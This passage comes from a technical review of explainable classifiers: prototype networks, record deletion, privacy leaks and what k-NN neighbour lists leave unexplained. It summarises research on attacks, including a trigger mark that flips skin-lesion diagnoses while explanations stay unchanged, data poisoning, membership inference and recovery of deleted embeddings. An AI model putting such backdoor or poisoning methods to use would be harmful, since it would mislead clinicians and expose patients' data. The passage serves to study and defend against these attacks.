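Noise of this kind rarely occurs by accident, so Hoffmann and colleagues ran a second experiment with JPEG compression, which is more ordinary and leaves marks that people barely notice. They strongly compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species. One network's accuracy fell from 80.2% on test images with the same pattern of compression to 44.8% on the original test images.

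The network had evidently learned to use compression marks to rule out half of the species, but its explanations showed heads and wings, with no sign that the marks mattered. A hospital could have the same problem if most of its cancer images came from one scanner, and a doctor looking at matching patches of tissue would have no way to notice.

The fix is simple for someone who knows the cause. When the researchers compressed a random half of all training images, accuracy on the original test images was 76.3%, about the same as for a network trained without compression. However, they would not have learned from the displayed patches that compression was the problem.

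### Pixels outside the box

If a highlighted box shows what produced a similarity score, changing the rest of the image should not change the score. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this on the bird photographs in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test image, they took the best-matching prototype and drew a box around the top 10% of its similarity map. They then searched for changes to the pixels outside the box that would lower the prototype's score.

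ProtoPNet's scores fell by an average of 23.7%. After the changes, more than 13 additional prototypes of other species typically scored higher than the original best match.

The researchers also tried two repairs. The first covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise so that the network learns to use smaller regions. The second passes each training image through the network again with everything outside the highlighted region hidden, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. The table shows results for ProtoPNet and three later designs, each with the version of the repairs that worked best for it.

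| Network | Fall in similarity score | Fall after repair | Accuracy, original and changed images | The same after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 76.4%, 68.2% | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 81.6%, 75.8% | 82.6%, 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 80.8%, 76.0% | 81.2%, 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 82.5%, 70.4% | 82.9%, 78.0% |

The fall in similarity is more informative, since deliberate changes to an image can also mislead ordinary networks. The changes were chosen to do damage, so the scores probably depend less on the background in everyday use. Even so, ProtoPNet's score could fall by a quarter without any change to the part of the bird the user was looking at.

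These repairs have only minor drawbacks. On its own, covering random rectangles cut ProtoPNet's fall in similarity to 5.0% and raised accuracy on the original images from 76.4% to 78.6%. The second pass through the network adds about 40% to training time.

### Birds classified by car parts

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether the prototypes have to resemble the query at all. They used ProtoViT, a 2024 design that also has a projection step and uses a transformer encoder. After training it on birds, they replaced every prototype with the most similar patch from a collection of car photographs, then trained the network a little further. In a milder version, the patches came from photographs of bird species outside the original 200.

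| Encoder | Original birds | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the CaiT encoder, replacing birds with cars lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. One network recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car headlight (similarity 3.23 out of 4).

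A likely reason is that the prototypes work as reference points. You can locate a point on a map from its distances to any three towns that are not in a line. Similarly, a bird's similarities to 2,000 car patches can describe its embedding well enough for the final layer to identify the species. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the prototypes capture anything a birdwatcher would recognise.

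The car explanations are still faithful, because the network computed its scores from car patches. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary bird prototypes are meaningless. Most users would notice a headlight if they saw enough of the picture. But Baniecki and Biecek argue that people who expect to see a resemblance tend to find one, especially when the patches are small.

Projection made this substitution possible. PIP-Net, a 2023 design, has no projection step, which protects it from the substitution. However, it finds training patches to illustrate its prototypes only after training, so the displayed patches are post hoc.

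PIP-Net has a different weakness. Baniecki and Biecek trained versions of it to classify skin lesions but switch the diagnosis when a small mark appeared in a corner of the image. They also trained these versions to give similar explanations with and without the mark. In the most successful case, the mark switched 91.0% of diagnoses, while accuracy on unmarked images was 87.5%, compared with 87.6% before the attack. The attack requires control over training, so it matters most to a hospital that buys a trained model from someone else.

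Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototypes are useful for questioning a network but do not justify trusting it more than an ordinary network. For secure applications, they suggest concept bottleneck models, which predict named features, such as wing colour, and then derive the class from them. These models usually need training images labelled for each feature, and their explanations do not refer to training records.

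### Replies and newer designs

Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. Other researchers have tried to add explanations or correct specific faults. An early reply, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), leaves ProtoPNet as it is and adds a second explanation of what each learned prototype represents. This could help a user who cannot tell whether two patches match in colour or in shape. But the second explanation is post hoc, something ProtoPNet's designers had wanted to avoid.

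The fault that Sacha and colleagues measured can also be removed by design. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), the network divides the object into parts and compares each part, and each pair of parts, with a learned prototype. Each comparison uses only the image patches that the explanation credits for it. Part k contributes the following amount to the score of class c:

$$z_c^{(k)} = s\, w_k\,\big(\cos(f_k, P_{ck}) - 1\big)$$

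Here f_k describes the part, P_ck is the prototype, w_k is the share of the object that the part covers, and s is a learned scale. A perfect match contributes zero and anything else subtracts from the score. A wing that covers 20% of a bird subtracts 0.02s if its cosine similarity to the prototype is 0.9, and 0.1s if it is 0.5. The class score is exactly the sum of these terms and those for pairs of parts, so a user can check the arithmetic.

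This makes the highlighted region trustworthy but does not restore the link to a training record. The system shows each part next to the same part in training images of the predicted class, but it computes the score from the learned prototype, so those images are only illustrations.

Rectangular boxes are also a poor fit for many features. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) deals with horns and facial markings, which have irregular outlines and may consist of separate pieces. Its prototypes are sets of patch embeddings that can form any shape. The initial sets come from real example images, but training adjusts how they match. The final layer has no negative weights, so a match can never lower a class's score, which makes the sum easier to read.

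Several prototypes of one class can also end up representing the same thing, so only one or two of ten prototypes may be distinct. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) counters this with a geometric constraint that keeps a class's prototypes apart. It retains a strict projection step, so each prototype still corresponds to a real training patch.

*OPAL* (2026) instead fixes each class's prototypes as directions at right angles to one another, then trains the encoder to match them. In its examples with five prototypes per class, different prototypes mark different parts of an animal, and the same prototype marks the same part in different images, such as the ears of Abyssinian cats. Even if the matching parts look sensible, these prototypes are not training examples, because their directions were fixed before the encoder learned from any image.

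The best-matching prototypes alone may not determine the prediction, because the remaining prototypes also add to the scores. An abductive explanation instead gives a set of facts that guarantees the prediction whatever the other values are. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends this approach from networks that use straight-line distance to designs with other measures of similarity. The guarantee concerns the network's internal values, so it cannot show that a person would find a matching patch similar or that the network ignored a compression mark.

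## Does deleting a record from the memory remove its influence?

Suppose a patient withdraws from a study and asks the hospital to erase their data, as European law allows. If the hospital used the data to train an ordinary neural network, the patient's record has affected the network's weights, and the only sure way to remove that effect is to retrain the network without the record. Removing a record's influence seems much simpler with a stored-example classifier, because a deleted record can no longer vote on predictions.

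If the distance function is fixed in advance, deleting a record removes its influence completely and immediately. The distances from a query to the other records do not depend on the deleted record, so the next vote is the same as if the hospital had never stored it.

However, many distances are partly computed from the stored records. The basic distance that Cunningham and Delany describe rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1, and the smallest and largest stored values set the scale. In this invented example, the query is a patient aged 45 with a protein level of 14:

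| Patient | Age | Protein | Label | Distance, original scale | Distance, scale recomputed without patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | healthy | 0.29 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 60 | 14 | ill | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 50 | 110 | ill | 1.21 | – |

With k = 1, patient 1 is the nearest neighbour and the prediction is "healthy". Patient 3 has no vote but sets the top of the protein scale. If the hospital deletes patient 3 and keeps the old scale, the prediction stays "healthy". If it recomputes the scale, the protein range shrinks from 100 to 4, patient 2 becomes the nearest neighbour and the prediction changes to "ill". To remove patient 3's influence, the hospital has to recompute everything it derived from the records.

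An encoder is also derived from data, and it is much harder to recompute than a scale. How much influence remains after a record is deleted therefore depends on whether the encoder was trained on that record.

### An encoder trained on the same records

In the wrapper boxes that Su and colleagues tested, the encoder had learned from every stored record, so deleting a record changes only the vote. If a website deletes one of the 6,980 ToxiGen statements, that statement no longer appears in any trace, but it still influences the embeddings of the other 6,979. Removing that influence would require retraining the encoder without the statement and recomputing all the embeddings. One statement in 6,980 probably has little effect, but the trace cannot show how much.

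*Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) shows that encoders trained without labels can also memorise parts of individual training images, and that an attacker can extract this information. Some training methods were much less prone to memorisation than others.

Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, tried to keep details peculiar to individual training images out of the network's weights. For each image, their system stores an embedding from a frozen encoder and a list of learned numbers meant to hold those details. A second network classifies a query from its pixels and the lists of its nearest neighbours. Training sometimes hides the pixels and sometimes the list, so that the network learns to use both. To delete an image, the system drops its embedding and list, which takes practically no time. Methods that delete images by adjusting an ordinary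 network's weights took between 106 seconds and 32 minutes on CIFAR-10.

A system may classify a deleted image correctly because the image resembles others, so a correct prediction does not prove that the deletion failed. Laguna and colleagues therefore compared their system with a copy trained from scratch without the deleted images. After they deleted 10% of a collection of skin photographs, the two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points across four measures of accuracy and leakage. The best of the weight-adjusting methods differed from its own retrained copy by an average of 2.9 points.

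The second network has still trained on every image, and Laguna and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that it retains nothing. A plain k-NN vote on the frozen encoder avoids this problem if the encoder never saw the images, but it was less accurate (74.6% against 81.1% on the skin photographs, and 91.1% against 92.6% on CIFAR-10).

### A model that reads the whole memory first

KernelICL, which Miftachov and colleagues built for data tables, was trained on synthetic tables, so no real patient's record has affected its learned weights. But its encoder processes the whole memory, including the labels, before the vote. For example, its first stage summarises each column of the table and uses the summaries in every embedding, so a record with no vote weight can still affect the result, much as patient 3 did.

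Deleting a record completely therefore means running the remaining table through the encoder again, which takes far less computation than training an encoder. On the 55 test datasets, KernelICL took an average of 1.4 seconds per dataset with k = 5, and 69 seconds when it also chose k by testing several values on the stored records. If k was chosen this way, a complete deletion also requires choosing it again, because the deleted record contributed to the choice.

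### An encoder trained on other data

Geirhos and colleagues say that deleting a photograph from their classifier's memory removes its influence completely, provided the encoder never trained on it. They suggest training the encoder on public images and keeping private ones only in the memory, which could stay on a local device.

A hospital that follows this advice needs to know which images its encoder was trained on. That is difficult when the developer collected millions of images from the web, and a copy of a patient's photograph might be among them. If it is, deleting the hospital's copy would remove its vote but leave the encoder unchanged.

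### An encoder that has never seen a real image

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, avoided this uncertainty by training an encoder only on computer-generated patterns:

1. Short graphics programs generate pictures of abstract shapes and textures.
2. For more variety, another program takes three of these pictures, groups the pixels of one by colour and uses the groups as a stencil to combine the other two. The most accurate version also blends the resulting pictures with one another.
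3. The encoder learns to give similar embeddings to a whole picture and to parts of it.
4. The researchers freeze the encoder, compute embeddings of real photographs and store them with their labels. A k-NN vote then classifies new photographs.

All the real images are therefore in the memory, where anyone running the system can delete them. The table compares this encoder with others of the same design. Places is a collection of photographs of scenes such as rooms and landscapes.

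| Encoder's training images | Flowers | Birds | Food | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83.4% | 55.2% | 64.5% | 68.9% |
| Places photographs | 59.5% | 19.1% | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| Generated patterns, best version | 75.2% | 27.1% | 48.7% | 37.9% |
| None (random weights) | 11.2% | 1.9% | 5.3% | 1.8% |

On ImageNet, an encoder trained on the patterns scores about 9 percentage points lower than one trained on Places and 31 points lower than one trained on ImageNet's own photographs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues consider Places the fairer comparison, because ImageNet's training photographs show the same kinds of object as the test.

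On flowers and birds, the encoder trained on patterns did better than the one trained on Places, though it still misclassified nearly three in four birds. The researchers suggest that the Places encoder uses some of its capacity for associations between parts of scenes, which do not help distinguish one flower from another.

The encoder trained on patterns may make errors on ImageNet because it was not trained on images of real objects, so it has not learned that an object's parts belong together even if they look different. For example, it treated the body, dial and pointer of a weighing scale as unrelated regions, and the nearest stored photograph had similar-looking regions but showed something else.

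Results on medical images were more encouraging. On seven of ten collections, the best of five encoders trained on generated images matched or beat the best accuracy in the paper that introduced the collections. Choosing the best encoder separately for each collection makes the method look somewhat better than it is. On one of the other three collections, which contains tissue images, the best encoder reached 58.7% accuracy, compared with 70.3% in that paper.

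### Which images change a prediction?

Since the encoder contains nothing from the real photographs, the effect of deleting one is easy to calculate by recounting the votes without it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did this for ImageNet and found that fewer than 0.6% of the stored photographs (at most about 7,700 of 1.28 million) changed at least one test prediction when removed. The share was higher for more accurate encoders.

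They call the other photographs private, with reference to differential privacy, a standard definition that limits how much one record can affect a program's output. For two datasets D and D′ that differ only in that record, and any set S of possible outputs, the program A must satisfy

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the output about whether the record was there. A k-NN vote is not random, so it can meet this condition only if the output is the same with and without the record. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked whether this was true of the predictions on their test images.

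This is much weaker than a guarantee of privacy. Someone looking for a particular photograph can submit a query very close to it, where its vote matters most, and the test images may not include such a query. The check also covers only the predicted class, so a photograph could appear in hundreds of traces and shift the vote shares each time without changing any prediction.

Duplicates cause another problem. If the memory holds two copies of a photograph, deleting either one may change no predictions, so both count as private, even though deleting both might change several. Differential privacy normally has to hold for every possible memory, including one without the second copy. The 0.6% figure is good evidence that single deletions rarely change ImageNet predictions, but it does not show that the other 99.4% of photographs are safe from discovery.

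### Deleted records that stay on disk

A deletion can also fail in the database. Large memories often use a search index that links each record to similar records, and the search follows these links. Removing a record would break some search paths, so many databases only mark it as deleted and leave it out of the results.

In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues stored embeddings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles in a ChromaDB database and deleted 500 of them. The database no longer returned these records, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from its files. A program that turns embeddings back into approximate text recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people. It recovered almost nothing from embeddings of real intensive-care notes, which were unlike the text it was trained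 on. A k-NN classifier identified the right person from deleted face embeddings 99% of the time.

The attack requires access to the raw files, for example through a stolen backup. To counter it, Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypt the embeddings and destroy the key when someone requests deletion, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records. This works only if no copy of the key survives, and they found that ordinary database deletion can leave the key recoverable too.

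The links that the index made when it stored a record can also remain after the record is deleted. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) reports that deleting a record shifts later search results more than deleting another record from the same cluster does, and attributes this to those links. None of the remedies tested removed the effect. A classifier that compares the query with every stored embedding has no such links.

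### Showing people's records

A record that stays in the memory can compromise a patient's privacy, because a classifier that explains a diagnosis by showing its neighbours shows one patient's data to someone treating another. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) argues that images used this way need to be anonymised first, and that the anonymised images must still be intelligible and show the medical evidence.

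Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, trained a network that separates the features that identify a patient from those that show the disease, then replaces the identifying features with those of an invented person. The doctor sees a realistic image with the original medical content, but not the image that the classifier compared with the query. If the classifier relied on something that the replacement altered, the explanation would not show it. A hospital could avoid this by storing and comparing only the anonymised images, though this might make the classifier less accurate.

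### What the answers reveal

A classifier can reveal whose records are in its memory even if it hides the neighbours behind each prediction. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record uses a model's answers to find out whether that record was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this on commercial machine learning services in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, using datasets that included hospital discharge data. If a memory holds only the records of patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record is in it reveals their diagnosis.

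This attack is easy against nearest-neighbour classifiers that use inverse-distance weights, because a stored record identical to the query gets almost the whole vote. If an attacker submits a patient's exact measurements and gets an answer with nearly 100% confidence, they can infer that the memory probably contains a record of that patient or of someone with the same measurements.

An attacker who can also add records can learn more. Suppose the nearest record to a chosen query is labelled "ill" and k = 1. The attacker adds records labelled "healthy" at distances of 5, 4 and 3 from the query, one at a time. If the prediction changes only after the third, the hidden record is between 3 and 4 away. Repeating this with other queries narrows down the record's position. *Exploring Privacy Preservation in Outsourced K-Nearest Neighbors with Multiple Data Owners* (2015) concludes that exact k-NN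 cannot be secure against anyone who can both add records and submit queries. The weakness arises because the region whose records vote shrinks as records are added, so the paper proposes a kernel vote instead.

Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, measured membership attacks on the tabular foundation model TabPFN, which does not take an explicit vote. These are averages over five datasets:

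| What the attacker can do | Ranking score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Stored records found, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| See the predicted class | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| See the class probabilities | 0.73 | 9.9% |
| See the class and add records | 0.81 | 29.7% |
| See the probabilities and add records | 0.96 | 75.4% |

Returning only the predicted class greatly reduces the privacy risk if outsiders cannot add records, but averages can hide the risk to particular people. In a test on maternal health records, *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) found that attacks on recent versions of TabPFN and TabICL were almost always right about the most vulnerable records.

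Published Shapley values can also reveal whether someone's record was in the training data, and *Threshold KNN-Shapley* includes a working attack that does this. Other kinds of explanation are not necessarily safer than showing the neighbours. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) found that explanations showing how strongly each input feature affected a prediction can also reveal who was in the training data.

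These leaks can undermine even a correct deletion. Suppose an employee learns from the classifier's answers that a patient's record is in the memory, and for that reason alone has the hospital delete their own. If the hospital later deletes the patient's record too, the employee's record is still missing because the patient's was once there. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) proves more generally that if deletion requests can depend on earlier outputs, complete deletion also requires privacy for the records that remain.

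### What privacy costs

*Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) describes and tests Private-kNN, which uses randomness to protect the stored records. For each query, the system draws a random sample of the records, finds the k nearest in the sample, adds random noise to the vote counts and returns the class with the highest total. A given record is often missing from the sample, and when it is present, the noise helps to hide its vote. But if the system showed the neighbours behind a prediction, it would reveal the information the noise is meant to hide. An auditor who could see the neighbours would still need to know the noise to reproduce the prediction.

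Wahdany and colleagues replace the whole memory with invented records. They divide the private records among several copies of TabPFN, which vote on a label for each invented record. After adding noise to the votes, the system keeps only the invented records whose labels had enough support. In a test on credit records, the membership attack then did little better than guessing.

A stricter guarantee lowers accuracy more. Averaged over the classes and five datasets, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 71.2% with ε = 10 and to 55.6% with ε = 1; guessing would score about 50%. By the formula above, ε = 1 means that one person's record can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most 2.7. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is weak even though the attack failed in practice. In either case, a trace would end at invented records and could not lead back to the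 real records that determined their labels.

### Poisoned records

Anyone who can add records can try to change predictions, which is known as data poisoning. Changing a k-NN prediction on ToxiGen took a median of 211 deletions, but adding three statements can be enough. With k = 5, three new statements that are closer to the query than any others have a majority of the votes, whatever the rest of the memory contains.

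A larger k makes this harder. If all 101 neighbours agree, 50 added records can reduce the vote to 51 against 50 but cannot change the result. In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) show that the k-NN vote provides guarantees of this kind on its own. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these were stronger than the guarantees of the best specialised defences at the time, which train many classifiers on different parts of the data and let them vote. However, a larger k also makes the trace longer and, when distant neighbours count as much as near ones, often lowers accuracy.

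Li, Wang and Wang (2023) offer a more direct test for a particular query in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*. Their program tries to prove that a given amount of poisoning could not have changed the prediction. If it can't, it searches for a case in which the poisoning would have changed it. The program reached a definite answer for most test inputs.

Guarantees about the vote do not cover an encoder that was trained on the poisoned records. If the encoder was not trained on them, a k-NN classifier has a practical advantage over an ordinary network, because the trace includes any poisoned record that voted, and deleting that record removes its vote from every later prediction.

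## What does a correct list of neighbours leave unexplained?

A k-NN classifier that displays its neighbours can show exactly which records' labels it counted in the vote. To understand why it gave its answer, a user also needs to know why these records, out of all those in memory, counted as similar to the query.

Suppose a classifier stores two patients and uses straight-line distance with k = 1. The query is a patient aged 50 with a temperature of 39.0 °C.

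| Patient | Age | Temperature | Label | Distance, age in years | Distance, age in decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 36.8 °C | healthy | 2.97 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 60 | 39.1 °C | infected | 10.00 | 1.00 |

With age in years, the classifier shows patient 1 and predicts "healthy". With age in decades, it shows patient 2 and predicts "infected". Both traces are faithful, but the user can't see from either one that the prediction depends on how many years count as much as one degree. The prediction changes when that number is about 4.5.

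Designers often rescale the features so that they don't have to choose units. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) gave every feature an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*. With this scaling, a difference of one standard deviation in age counts as much as one in temperature. This is a sensible default, but it has no medical basis. With only two features, the designer can at least tell the doctor the rule.

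### Similarity that nobody can read

When a system compares photographs using an encoder, there is no simple rule to explain why two of them matched. The distance adds up differences across perhaps 1,024 numbers, none of which has a name, so users have to guess the reason from the photographs. If a husky's neighbours all show huskies in snow, the encoder may have matched the dogs, the snow or both.

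The guess can be wrong even when the prediction is right. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that models trained without labels are often "right for the wrong reasons", and identifies the learning methods' built-in tendencies as a primary cause. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements. Many stored-example classifiers use encoders trained without labels, including the one Geirhos and colleagues built on DinoV2.

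A user could test a guess by editing the query. If the neighbours stay the same after the user paints out the snow, the snow probably mattered little. But each guess requires a new search, and the trace doesn't show which guesses to try.

### Distances in many dimensions

Distances can also become less informative as the number of features grows. Suppose there are n independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each feature adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance between two random points, so a typical distance is about √(n/6). The typical distance grows with n, but the standard deviation stays at about 0.24.

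With two features and a million stored records, the nearest record is typically about 0.0005 from the query and the average record about 0.52, roughly a thousand times as far. With 1,024 features, the nearest is about 11.9 away and the farthest about 14.1. The distances to the tenth and eleventh nearest records differ by about 0.05%, but with k = 10 only the tenth votes. Kevin Beyer and colleagues proved in 1999 that, under broad conditions, the nearest and farthest distances become nearly equal as the number of features grows.

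Real embeddings are not this bad, because their numbers are correlated and training tends to group similar inputs. With DinoV2, the single nearest photograph has the right label 81.1% of the time among 1,000 classes, which would be impossible if the distances had no contrast. A display can let users check the contrast by showing the distances to the last record that voted, the first that did not, and a record picked at random.

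In the same example, a record with the value 0.5 on all 1,024 features is typically about 9.2 from a query, closer than the nearest of the million others. Adding it to the memory would make it the nearest neighbour of almost every query, and with k = 1 its label would decide almost every prediction. In 2010, Miloš Radovanović and colleagues studied such records, which they called hubs, and found them in many real datasets, though real hubs are usually much less extreme.

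A single trace shows that a hub is close to the query, but not that it is also close to many other queries. Counting how often each record appears in other traces would reveal this. With k = 10 and 50,000 test queries, a photograph in a memory of 1.28 million appears in 0.4 traces on average, so one that appears in hundreds may well be a hub.

### Features missing from the data

Records can also look similar because the data leave out the feature on which they differ. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, an argument against explaining predictions by examples, shows that dropping a feature can reorder the neighbours. Suppose an insurer compares a new customer with three earlier ones:

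| Earlier customer | Difference in years of driving | Difference in drinks per week | Distance, both features | Distance, driving only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4.1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5.1 | 1 |

With both features, A is nearest and C is farthest. If the insurer has no data on drinking, C becomes nearest, and the display presents it as the best comparison.

Dodge contrasts cases where relevant features are missing with chess, where the position on the board contains everything relevant. Missing features probably damage every kind of explanation, but Dodge expects them to damage example-based explanations most, because these depend on distance. This is plausible, but Dodge offers no measurements.

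Examples also have an advantage over a list of feature weights here, because a stored record can lead to information that the classifier never used. A doctor who opens a neighbour's full file may notice that the patient was taking a drug that raises body temperature.

### Which features decided the vote?

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that a list of neighbours is impractical when each has hundreds or thousands of features and nobody knows which of them matter. An explanation can instead identify the features of the query that led to the prediction.

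For two classes and straight-line distance, the method of Bley and colleagues starts from an exact rewriting of the vote. With k = 5, the winning class is the one whose third-nearest record is closer to the query. In general, it is enough to compare the record in place (k + 1)/2 of each class. If u₊ and u₋ are these two records, the difference between their squared distances splits into one term per feature:

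$$g(q) = \lVert q-u_-\rVert^2 - \lVert q-u_+\rVert^2 = \sum_f \big[(q_f-u_{-,f})^2 - (q_f-u_{+,f})^2\big]$$

A positive total means the + class wins. In the two-patient example, let "infected" be the + class. With age in years, age contributes 4 − 100 = −96 and temperature contributes 4.84 − 0.01 = 4.83, so age decides the prediction. With age in decades, age contributes only −0.96, so temperature decides it. A doctor who saw these numbers would know that the fever had almost no effect on the first classifier's prediction.

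Bley and colleagues' full method spreads the score over several records around place (k + 1)/2 and adjusts the point from which it measures each feature's contribution. They tested it by removing features in order of assigned importance and measuring how soon the prediction changed. On 9 of 11 datasets, it did better than two general-purpose methods, occlusion (which hides one feature at a time) and SHAP (which hides many combinations). On a scale from −1 to 1, where lower is better, it scored 0.19 on chest X-rays, against 0.85 for SHAP. Occlusion often reveals nothing because hiding a single pixel rarely changes a vote. Some of the other wins were small, and on a dataset of raisins the difference from SHAP was within the margin of error.

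*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) proposes a simpler score. For each feature, it subtracts the query's average distance to points of the predicted class from its average distance to the other points. The score is easy to compute, but unlike the formula above, it doesn't reproduce the vote.

### Sufficient features and smallest changes

Barceló and colleagues study two other kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason, like the abductive explanations of prototype networks, is a set of features that guarantees the prediction. A counterfactual explanation is a version of the query, ideally changed as little as possible, that gets a different prediction.

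In a medical version of one of their examples, the memory holds all eight combinations of three yes-or-no findings: fever, cough and a positive test. The label is "ill" if the test is positive and the patient has at least one of the two symptoms. A new patient has none of the three findings, so with k = 1 the prediction is "healthy". The negative test is a sufficient reason by itself. So is the absence of both fever and cough, though neither absence is enough alone. The smallest change that flips the prediction is a positive test plus one symptom.

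The researchers also applied this to handwritten digits. A classifier with k = 1 correctly recognised a 4, and the smallest change that made it predict a 9 instead involved 13 of the image's 784 pixels. These pixels correspond to structural differences between the two digits, so they explain the prediction better than a picture of another 4 would.

Such explanations are harder to compute for some distance measures than for others. In the table, "feasible" means the computing time grows as a fixed power of the data size when k is fixed. "Hard" means every known method takes exponentially growing time in the worst case.

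| Task | Straight-line distance | Sum of differences | Number of differing yes-or-no features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that flips the prediction | feasible | hard | hard |
| Check whether given features suffice | feasible | feasible for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 | feasible for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 |
| Find a sufficient set with no feature to spare | feasible | feasible for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 | feasible for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 |
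| Find the smallest sufficient set | hard | hard | hard |

The last two tasks differ because a set from which no feature can be dropped need not be the smallest. In the medical example, neither feature can be dropped from "no fever and no cough", but "negative test" is shorter. To find such a set, a program can start with all the features and drop each one in turn if the rest still suffice. Finding the smallest set is hard even for k = 1. Barceló and colleagues proved this by showing that any method for it would also solve vertex cover, the well-known hard problem of finding the fewest points in a network that touch every link.

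Straight-line distance is easier to work with because the points equally far from two records form a flat surface. The region where the classifier predicts a given class is then made up of flat-sided shapes, which standard optimisation methods can search. If distance is instead the sum of differences, these surfaces bend. Even with straight-line distance, the number of shapes grows rapidly with k, and for counterfactuals the researchers show that this dependence on k is probably unavoidable.

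Hard problems can still be manageable at moderate sizes. In the researchers' experiments with k = 1, computing an explanation took less than two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of records. Those datasets are far smaller than a stored set of a million photographs.

A guarantee that covers every possible value can also require so many features that the explanation is useless. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, describe a looser guarantee, under which the prediction only has to stay the same with a chosen probability. In the medical example, the absence of fever alone does not guarantee "healthy". But if the other two findings are equally likely to be present or absent, the prediction stays "healthy" in three of four cases, so this one feature is enough when the chosen probability is 75%.

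These methods explain a prediction using the numbers that the distance is computed from. For a classifier with an encoder, they might report that numbers 17 and 803 of the embedding are enough to determine the prediction, which doesn't help a reader understand it. An explanation in terms of pixels has to go through the encoder, and then the feasible cases in the table no longer apply. Bassan and colleagues cite earlier proofs that finding the smallest set of inputs that can flip a prediction is hard for neural networks.

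### Neighbours shown for a model that did not use them

Many systems display similar training examples next to a prediction from a model that doesn't predict from stored examples. Dodge considers this a bad idea, partly because such post hoc explanations are not sound, meaning they contain something untrue about how the model works.

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) measured how badly this can go wrong. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Its five features, including age group and number of earlier convictions, allow only 200 combinations of values. The training set had 4,222 records, so the system could often explain a prediction by finding everyone with the same features as the defendant and reporting how many had the predicted label. For one defendant, it reported 10 identical people in the training set, 6 of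 whom had reoffended.

For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted label, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. For 24%, the share was between 45% and 55%, which is hardly an argument either way. (The two groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added.)

A prediction can be right even when the neighbours' outcomes contradict it. Logistic regression estimates the effect of each feature from all the training records, which can be more reliable than counting ten people. But telling a defendant that only four of ten identical people reoffended gives them a reason to reject the prediction without explaining it.

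### When the nearest pattern disagrees with the model

The mismatch can be concentrated in the cases where an explanation matters most. In *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*, Thériault and Tantari (2025) studied a network that classifies handwritten digits by their similarity to 1,000 stored patterns, which are learned prototypes rather than training records. The network retrieves the patterns together rather than one at a time, and each pattern's weight in the prediction grows exponentially with its similarity to the query. The network classified 96% of the test digits correctly.

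The single most similar pattern belonged to the class the network predicted for about 98% of all test digits. This figure was about 99% for digits the network classified correctly, but only about 70% for those it got wrong. The most similar pattern's class can differ from the predicted class because many patterns contribute to each prediction.

These figures imply about 400 errors on 10,000 test digits. In about 120 of those errors, and in about 100 of the 9,600 correct predictions, a user who saw only the nearest pattern would see a digit of a different class from the prediction. Such a disagreement is a useful warning, because the network is wrong in roughly half of these cases, compared with 4% overall. But in the other 280 or so errors, the nearest pattern has the same wrong class as the prediction, so the user gets no warning.

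### What remains when the neighbours really vote

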